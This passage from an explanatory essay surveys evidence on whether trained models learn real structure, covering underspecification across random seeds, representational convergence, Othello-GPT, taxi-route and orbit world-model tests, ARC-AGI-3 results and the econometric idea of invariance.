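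In each case the success supports a limited realism. A network that passes with reversed shades has probably learned to use the shapes of cells, so a user has reason to expect it to work with other dyes. The result does not show how the network would respond to a tumour whose cells have a different shape. The calculation also assumed that shape and shade were the only possibilities. An opaque network might rely on the thickness of the slice or the sharpness of the scanner, and the test would not rule out either.

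## Different rules that fit the same training data

Many different rules would pass the usual tests of a trained model. Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when rival theories fit the evidence equally well. For a trained model, the rivals are functions that make the same number of errors on held-out data but give different outputs on other inputs.

### Adding binary numbers

Lopez-Paz gives a simple example. A developer trains a network to add pairs of three-digit binary numbers until it makes no mistakes. There are eight such numbers, from 000 to 111, so there are 64 sums to learn. The network could store all of them in a lookup table, or it could learn the carry rule that children learn, adding each column from the right and carrying a 1 whenever the column's total is 2 or more. Both methods get all 64 sums right, including 101 + 011 = 1000. The carry rule also gives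 1001 + 0011 = 1100, but the table has no entry for that sum. Of the 256 sums of four-digit numbers, the table covers only the 64 in which both numbers begin with 0.

Holding out some of the sums would reveal a memorised table, because a network that had memorised 50 of them would have to guess the other 14, but it would not reveal every wrong rule. Suppose a network carries correctly through the first three columns, then writes a 1 in the fourth column whenever it finds a digit or a carry there. With three-digit numbers, only a carry can reach that column, so the network gets all 64 sums right, including any it has never seen. But when it adds 1000 to 1000, it gets 1000 instead of 10000. Lopez-Paz thinks that a network that fails on longer numbers has probably memorised a table, but he also allows for networks like this one, which add three-digit numbers correctly and behave unpredictably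 on longer ones.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

Real training data leave similar gaps. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. A neural network usually starts from random weights, set by an arbitrary number called the random seed. The team trained the same model many times with different seeds and confirmed that the copies had nearly the same held-out accuracy. They then gave the copies stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal differences that a held-out test misses.

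In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another huge collection of images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. They stress-tested the copies on digitally corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy as a percentage, with the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points, in brackets.

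| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was almost no guide to accuracy on corrupted ones, so nobody could have picked out the better copies beforehand. But the seed explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy. All 50 copies had come to depend on something that pixelation destroys. Their average accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated images, while individual copies typically differed from that average by two or three points.

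The choice of seed mattered more in an experiment on language. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT, then trained 20 versions of each copy to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models correlated about equally well with people's, at 0.87 to 0.90. The team then had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many other professions. If a model rates the doctor as more similar to the man, it associates the profession with men. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

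On both tasks, a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how strongly it associated professions with gender. Good performance therefore did not require the shortcut, and some seeds produced models that relied on it much less.

Less is known about how much larger models vary. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet ones. For BiT, a larger model, the figures were 6% and 25%. BiT's copies agreed more, but they were also more accurate, which leaves less room to disagree, and they had all started from the same pre-trained network. BERT, at 340 million parameters, is much smaller than current language models, so its results do not show how much those models vary. To repeat the experiment on one of them, a company would have to train it many times. Some later work on larger models instead compares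 how separately trained models organise their inputs, and its results are more encouraging for realists.

### What equal fit leaves open

If two rules fit the training data equally well, the fit gives no reason to believe one over the other. One may still be more likely to be right, and training may be more likely to find one than the other.

A network can add binary numbers one column at a time, using the same weights for every column and storing a single bit between columns. If it gets all 64 three-digit sums right, it must be right for numbers of any length, because it has already handled every combination of two digits and a carry. The data are the same as before, but this architecture cannot represent the lookup table or the rule that breaks down in the fourth column, because its designer built in the fact that addition works the same way in every column.

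A preference for simple functions can have a similar effect without anyone building in a fact about the subject. A lookup table for adding two ten-digit binary numbers needs over a million entries, while the carry rule is the same length however long the numbers are. The longer the numbers in training, the more strongly the preference favours the carry rule. But a preference for simplicity also favours colour over shape when a network learns to distinguish cows from camels, so it supports a rule only if there is some reason to think the preference suits the subject.

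If many trained copies of a model all extrapolate in the same way, something in the data, architecture or training procedure favors one of the rules that fit, though not necessarily the correct one. The copies also learn only rules that this procedure tends to find, so they do not address Stanford's worry about alternatives that nobody has conceived of.

Even someone who knows the right equations may need further evidence to choose their parameters. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with the epidemic model of susceptible, infected and removed people. Early in an outbreak, case numbers can be used to estimate only the difference between the infection rate β and the removal rate γ. Growth of about 20% a day fits β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, but it also fits β = 1.2 and γ = 1.0. The model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, but only 1.5% with the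 second. Fitting the early case numbers more closely would not help to choose between them. Doctors could do so by measuring how long patients stay infectious, which averages ten days under the first pair and one day under the second.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Realists can reply that the choice between rules looks far from arbitrary in practice, because separately trained models often end up alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim of this kind. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The paper relates its idea to convergent realism, the view of science that Laudan attacked.

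A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats as similar. The positions in one network's list do not correspond to those in another's, so Huh and colleagues compare neighbourhoods instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each pair i, they found the ten pictures whose representations were closest to that of its picture, and the ten captions closest to its caption. They then counted how many of the same pairs appeared in both sets:

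similarity = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Nₖ(picture i) ∩ Nₖ(caption i)| / k

Here n is 1,024, k is 10, and Nₖ is the set of the k nearest neighbours. Two models that organise everything the same way score 1, while unrelated models score about 0.01.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbourhoods matched those of vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Among the 78 vision models they also compared, those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while weaker models varied more.

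"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence between networks' representations. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to compute it. Third, the paper proposes that networks are biased towards simple fits and that this bias grows stronger as they get larger. The bias is important because a larger network can also compute more of the wrong rules.

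Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof about an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. With enough data and a suitable world, such a network will give them a similarity of

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant

If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for text, and networks trained on either will learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs and captions do not correspond one to one. For example, no picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

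The networks in this proof converge on how often things occur together in the world that supplied their training data. Suppose that grass appears in 20% of all scenes but in 80% of scenes with a cow. Ignoring the constant, the similarity between cows and grass is log 4, or about 1.4. In a region where grass is just as common in scenes without cows as in scenes with them, the similarity should be 0. A vision model and a language model trained on the first set of scenes would agree perfectly with each other but would both be wrong about that region.

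### What remains after the corrections

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that similarity scores can rise even when two networks have nothing in common. Some measures give unrelated representations a higher score when each representation is a longer list of numbers, as it is in wider networks. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck. Better models tend to be wider and deeper, so they can seem to converge when they do not.

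To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, searched again for the best match between layers, and repeated this many times. They counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. One common measure, linear CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement.

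*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on numerical similarities. For each model, the team therefore linked all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counted how many links two models had in common. With the same correction for chance, better models also shared more of these links, so the agreement is not only local. It weakened when the links also had to be of similar length. A structural realist might welcome the finding that these relations survive, but they are much less informative than Fresnel's equations, which gave exact amounts.

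The number of items matters even more. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 make up about 1% of the collection, so two models can agree just because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model might find another car at the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The similarity score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still far above chance. The drop isn't explained by the larger collection being a stricter test, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between pictures and text held steady.

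They also found that on tests of knowledge and reasoning, recent language models did not continue the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) partly recovered this trend when it compared 21 language models with a vision model, using pictures with careful, detailed descriptions. Scores on a general knowledge test correlated with similarity to the vision model at 0.66, and correcting for chance did not change this. The correlation was still 0.59 when the descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length, but only 0.46 with noisy Wikipedia captions. Scores on a mathematics test were not significantly linked to similarity. Similarity between vision and language models rose to just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These comparisons again used ten neighbours from 1,024 pairs, so the objection that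 the agreement is coarse remains unanswered.

On this evidence, vision and language models largely agree on broad categories, and better models may agree more, but they organise the details within those categories differently. Their agreement is therefore little reassurance to a user who needs a model to tell one kind of tumour from another.

Some critics accept the similarity but reject the Platonic explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds to cows and also to meadows without cows, something has to determine whether it represents cows and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "cow or meadow" and is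 always right. Measuring how its activity varies with another network's cannot settle this, because the other network might also respond to both.

### Agreement on the same artefact

Networks trained on the same slides would all learn the staining pattern, so agreement between models is weaker evidence of true structure when they share data. Suppose five teams collect data independently, and each dataset has a 20% chance of containing a particular artefact. The chance that all five contain it is about 0.03%. If the teams all download the same dataset, the chance is 20%, and their models may agree just as closely. Koepke and colleagues say that the broad agreement between vision and language models is "expected from overlapping internet data".

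D'Amour and colleagues describe a case in which agreement between models would be misleading. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with surgical ink before photographing them, and Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the marks. A mark can reflect something the doctor noticed but the photograph does not show, so a model must use the marks to reach the lowest possible error on such photographs. Changing the seed or using a larger network would not help. The best models here would agree because the wrong rule fits the data best, whereas the copies of BERT differed because more than one rule fit their training data.

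Agreement between pictures and text rules out some artefacts. Lens flare, for example, affects photographs but not captions, so a language model cannot have learned it from captions. But people decide both what to photograph and what to write about. If they like cows in meadows, both kinds of data will show cows there more often than they really are.

Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If 50 copies of a skin-cancer classifier, all trained on the same data, give conflicting diagnoses for a mole photographed at a new clinic, some of them must be wrong, and a doctor has good reason not to rely on any single copy. But all 50 could agree and still be wrong, for example because they all respond to pen marks on the skin, so the doctor still has to check for such marks.

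## Experiments on whether models learn the structure behind their data

Agreement between models is hard to interpret when nobody knows the right answer. Some researchers therefore train models on data from a system whose rules they know completely, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system. They can then compare what a model has learned with the system itself.

### What would count as learning the structure

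In a simple example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each move is one step left (L) or right (R) that stays on the line. The positions are the states of this system. A model learns to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without ever seeing the positions.

If the model has learned the structure, it should treat lists of moves that end at the same position alike. R and RRL both end at position 2, so it should allow the same moves after either. It should also distinguish position 2 from position 3, because the walker can step either way from both but can move LL only from 3. What the model has learned should also carry over to new tasks. If someone trains it further to report whether the walker is on an odd-numbered position, its answers should depend only on where each list ends.

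Checking whether the model's next move is legal is a much weaker test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that is always right about which moves are legal must allow exactly the same sequences as the true system, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a model that is almost always right.

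### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves in *Emergent World Representations*. The model received each move as one of 60 symbols, one for each square where players can place a disc, and had no information about the grid, the colours or the rules.

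One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. The first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, the second's 5.17%, and an untrained network's 93.29%. To rule out memorisation, the team removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. A network trained on the remaining games had an error rate of 0.02%.

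Li and colleagues then tested whether the network's internal activations encode the board. They used probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. Two-layer probes misclassified only 1.7% when applied to the network's best layer, compared with about 26% when applied to a network with random weights.

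The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers had labelled the discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

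A successful probe does not show that the network uses the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a two-layer probe might even have computed the board state itself. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, then ran the rest of the network from there. If five moves were legal on the altered board, for example, they compared those five with the network's top five choices, counting both omitted legal moves and included illegal moves as errors.

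The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its choices had not changed. On altered boards that no legal game could produce, it made 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. No such board had occurred in training, so this is good evidence that the network computes legal moves from something that works like a board. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

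Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested the finding beyond one small network in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

### A board made of local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. The network might do both with many small rules instead of one general method. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that describes Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics". One of the network's rules is roughly that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and other rules in later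 layers then correct the error.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board was fully correct, so deriving moves from a completed board can't be the whole explanation. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. But changing the internal board still changed the network's choices at that stage, which suggests that it uses both methods.

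Local rules can be compatible with a true world model. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this kind would need about 60 layers to update the board one move at a time, and Othello-GPT has eight. It therefore has to process many moves at once, and even a perfectly correct way of doing that might look like a collection of small checks when someone examines its parts. For a user, the local rules are good enough if together they give the right board for every history, including kinds that were rare in training.

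Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested this on both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games usually treated openings alike when they led to the same board, and it played almost perfectly even when the researchers replaced some of its moves. The version trained on championship games failed both tests. Experts avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, which may explain the difference. But the random training set also had about 180 times as many games, so the comparison does not show whether variety or quantity mattered more.

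### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, computed routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of directions such as "north" or "east". Networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters learned to predict the next direction. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with slightly altered street lengths, and one from random walks through the city.

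The networks did very well on ordinary tests. Their next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and at least 96% of their complete routes between new pairs of places used only real streets. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection with over 90% accuracy.

Two further tests used the standard set out above. In one, the researchers took two routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. In the other, they took two routes that led to different states. Some continuations were possible after only one of these routes, and the researchers measured what share of them the network also allowed after only that route. The best possible score on each test is 1.

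They then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one and let the network continue from there. A route to the destination always remained available.

| Result | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | 100% | 100% |
| Treats equivalent routes alike | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinguishes different states | 0.20 | 1.00 |
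| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid trips, 50% chance | 0% | 97% |
| Valid trips, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

A single detour seems to have been enough to make the network trained on shortest routes fail to complete a trip. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of trips that long (0.99³⁸) would have no detour, and the network completed 69%. Its training data included no routes that left the shortest path.

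Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by each network's routes. Their program used real streets unless a route required one that did not exist. The map from the random-walk network contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When the team added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone would not explain the network's map.

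The network that produced this map handled detours best, completing 97% of its trips even when half its turns could be replaced. An incoherent map therefore does not by itself mean that a model will fail under a particular shift. The network had trained on a wide variety of wandering routes, and it distinguished different states almost perfectly, though it often failed to recognise equivalent routes. Someone choosing between these networks for a city with many closed roads would learn more from the detour test than from the map.

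### The inductive bias probe

These tests examine a model on the task it was trained for. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues instead studied what a model learns from a small amount of data about a new task. Many functions fit a small dataset, and a learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of these functions rather than others. If a model has learned the structure of its training data, it should tend to learn functions that depend on the true state.

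Their inductive bias probe, which is a test of behaviour and does not read the activations, works as follows for a system such as the walker on the line:

1. The researchers specify the state that belongs to each input. For a list of moves, it is the final position.
2. They create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. In each one, they assign 0 or 1 to every position at random, then label 100 examples accordingly.
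3. They train a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. They give all the copies the same new inputs and compare the answers.

Two scores summarise the result:

Respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

Distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both scores are necessary because a model that always gave the same answer would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish between states.

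With five positions, every kind of network tested always predicted a legal next move. But a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running summary after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

On Othello, a transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello had therefore not made the network more likely to use the board on these new tasks. The trained network tended to give the same answer for different boards that had the same legal moves, as though it kept only the information about the board that it needed to choose the next move.

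The Othello scores may understate how well the network had learned the board. The labels were random, so two boards that differed by one disc could have opposite labels. A network that represented the board perfectly might still give similar boards similar answers, which would lower its score. Training on move lists had taught the network something about the board that carried over to a more natural task, deciding which player had more discs. The trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one.

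### The orbit model

For planetary motion, Vafa and colleagues knew the law as well as the state. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets affected only by the sun's gravity, and recorded the positions either every week or every six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

The model's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeated the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

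The team then ran the inductive bias probe. They created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which every output was a weighted sum of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that make up the state in Newton's mechanics. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

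They also trained the network further to predict gravitational force. After training on the true forces at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. In a larger experiment, they trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems, then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

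| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. If they were correct, the sun would pull on a comet just as hard at the edge of the solar system as at its closest approach. When the oracle made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law in every sample.

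Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. This may take the formulas too literally, because all five samples were drawn at random from the same set of predictions by one network. The search may have fitted different incidental features of a single irregular function. In either case, the network's predictions did not follow an inverse-square law.

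### Why accurate orbits and a wrong force law are compatible

A planet subject only to the sun's gravity repeats the same ellipse, so a network that has been given enough of the path can continue it without computing a force. For example, the Earth's orbit is nearly circular, and a rule that moves the Earth 6.9 degrees round the sun each week predicts its position well for years. The angle is different for other planets. Newton's law explains how it depends on distance from the sun, but a network can estimate each planet's angle from its earlier positions.

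A planet's path also contains no information about its mass. The force on a planet of mass m is its mass times its acceleration a, so Newton's law for a sun of mass M gives:

ma = GMm / r², and therefore a = GM / r²

Here G is a constant. The planet's mass cancels out, so a planet twice as heavy would follow the same orbit under twice the force. Training a network on the planet's positions doesn't push it to represent the mass, because the mass doesn't affect them.

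This alone cannot explain the failure. In the larger experiment, the training data included two force values from each test system, so the network had some information about the masses. Within a single system, only the distance changes, and it can be calculated from the positions. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and recovered the formula m₁/exp(r), which isn't Newton's law but does at least weaken with distance.

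The network showed no knowledge of the force when it learned a new task, but something inside it may still have corresponded to force while it was predicting orbits. Even so, a user would be right to worry about applying the model to new situations. If a passing star disturbed the planets, a rule that continued their old ellipses would fail. Newton's law would still apply if someone added the star's pull to the calculation. Le Verrier used that law to find Neptune from a similar disturbance, which he could not have done with ellipses alone.

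### Three changes that produce a force law

The failure came partly from how the orbit model received its coordinates and is not a fixed limit of transformers (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026, *From Kepler to Newton*). Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. The symbols didn't show which bins were close together, so the network had to learn this during training. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned it only roughly, and that its representation of a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Without reliable distances, the network had little chance of finding a force that depends on them.

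Liu and colleagues made three changes. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the network would learn to tolerate its own small errors, and limited how many earlier positions it received. They report that the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when given a long history, and developed internal representations of Newtonian force when given a very short one.

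A short calculation shows why the length of the history matters. For a small time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last corrects for gravity. In the units Liu and colleagues use, with GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2, this correction is 0.04 towards the sun at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 2. A network that receives only the last two positions has too little of the orbit to extrapolate its curve, so it has to learn this correction, which follows the inverse-square law.

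The changes relied on knowledge of physics, though they did not build the law itself into the network. Physicists know that a planet's next position depends on its present position and velocity, not on where it was a century ago. The simulations described by Liu and colleagues also kept the sun's mass the same in every system, which made the law easier to find. A suitable restriction led the network to learn structure that was not needed for accuracy on the original task, as it did for a network built to add every column of a binary sum in the same way. Someone who did not already know the law might have chosen the wrong restriction.

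### Arithmetic and larger language models

Language models trained on ordinary text may also lack a single general method for tasks that have one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that such models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. Vafa and colleagues cite this paper to support their interpretation of the Othello results.

An invented example shows how partial rules can combine to produce an exact answer. To add 23 and 34, a model might use one rule that places the answer between 50 and 68 based on the first digits. Another might use the last digits to predict that the answer ends in 7, which leaves 57 and 67. A third might rule out 67 because 3 and 4 add up to less than 10. Like the binary adder that went wrong in the fourth column, a model with these rules could pass a test on new pairs of two-digit numbers but fail on longer ones.

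In their taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to several language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed where all three people sat. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, however, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike.

The orbit study included a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and ten force values, with no indication that these were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor, even though such models train on a lot of text about physics. Companies have since released much stronger models, and this test is only weak evidence of how those would perform.

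Newer evidence is mixed. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested failed at maze tasks unless the instructions told them to reason explicitly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could write programs that simulate games. Of 135 programs, 134 passed the checks on whether they ran properly, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference version. The usual mistake was adding structure that did not belong. The study examined only the programs the models wrote, so it is not evidence about how they represent a game internally.

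### GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar games

The most impressive behavioural result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and used OpenAI's method of condensing long conversations.

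In the second harness, at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In the standard harness, it took notes on objects, coordinates and rules in its own compact notation. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote programs that modelled a game and checked their predictions against what happened. Memorised answers can't easily explain this behaviour, which is good evidence that Astra can build a working model of an unfamiliar system.

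The scores still do not show what structure the model contains. The harness changed the result by 37 percentage points for the same underlying model. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A low score may therefore reflect lost information rather than a failure to work out the rules.

A high score also has several possible explanations. A player can finish a level knowing only the rules that matter along one successful path, just as the taxi networks could find shortest routes without a coherent map. The testers could not read the reasoning that the second harness preserved. They could read Astra's notes, but those may not describe everything the model computes. Astra's programs are easier to assess because anyone can run one from two equivalent histories and check whether it treats them alike.

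Astra worked out the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game while playing it, whereas the orbit study tested what structure a network had kept from its training data. A model could be excellent at working out new rules and still rely on shortcuts from training when a task looks familiar. ARC Prize also notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real-world situations.

### From small models to large ones

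Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters, and the orbit model has 109 million. Both learned a single task from scratch. They show that a network can learn a usable representation of the board from moves alone, and that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without carrying a force law over to a new task. Neither possibility depends on model size, so accuracy alone does not show that a model has learned the underlying structure, even if the model is very large.

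The results from small models don't show how often large models fail in this way. A general language model learns from many kinds of data, including textbooks that state Newton's law. This variety may push it towards rules that work for many tasks, just as training on random walks helped the taxi network more than training on shortest routes did, but it also gives the model more shortcuts to learn. Size alone seems an unreliable remedy. In a simplified version of the orbit problem, Liu and colleagues found that longer internal representations did little to improve a network's map of space, while using fewer bins improved it greatly.

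The same tests would be harder to apply to a medical model. Vafa and colleagues could check for equivalent states because they had the street map, and could recognise a wrong force law because they knew the right one. A hospital has no complete list of the states a patient can be in. It can still test the model on patients who received unusual care, which is the equivalent of a detour, but it must first decide which changes are worth testing.

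## Invariance across environments as a test of structure

A hospital might test a model on patients who received unusual care to find out which of the model's learned regularities hold when conditions change. Economists and philosophers have long argued that such regularities are the best candidates for real structure, since a relation that depends on passing circumstances should fail when they change. A regularity is invariant if it holds across a stated set of environments or interventions. Machine learning researchers have tried to build invariance into training by collecting data from several environments and having the model rely only on regularities that hold in all of them.

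### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

The economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the idea with a car in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Someone who drives on a flat, dry road and records the accelerator's position and the car's speed will soon be able to predict the speed very accurately. But the relation may fail as soon as any part of the engine changes, while the laws of mechanics and heat that explain the engine still hold. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. The relation between pedal and speed has little autonomy, even if it fits the data better than any theory of engines.

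In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas applied similar reasoning to government policy. Many economists had thought that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had often moved in opposite directions. Lucas argued that people act on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the very relations that economists estimated under the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

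unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

where everything is in per cent. While people expect 2% inflation, the data fit the line "unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation" perfectly. A government that trusts this line will raise inflation to 6% and expect 3% unemployment. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%.

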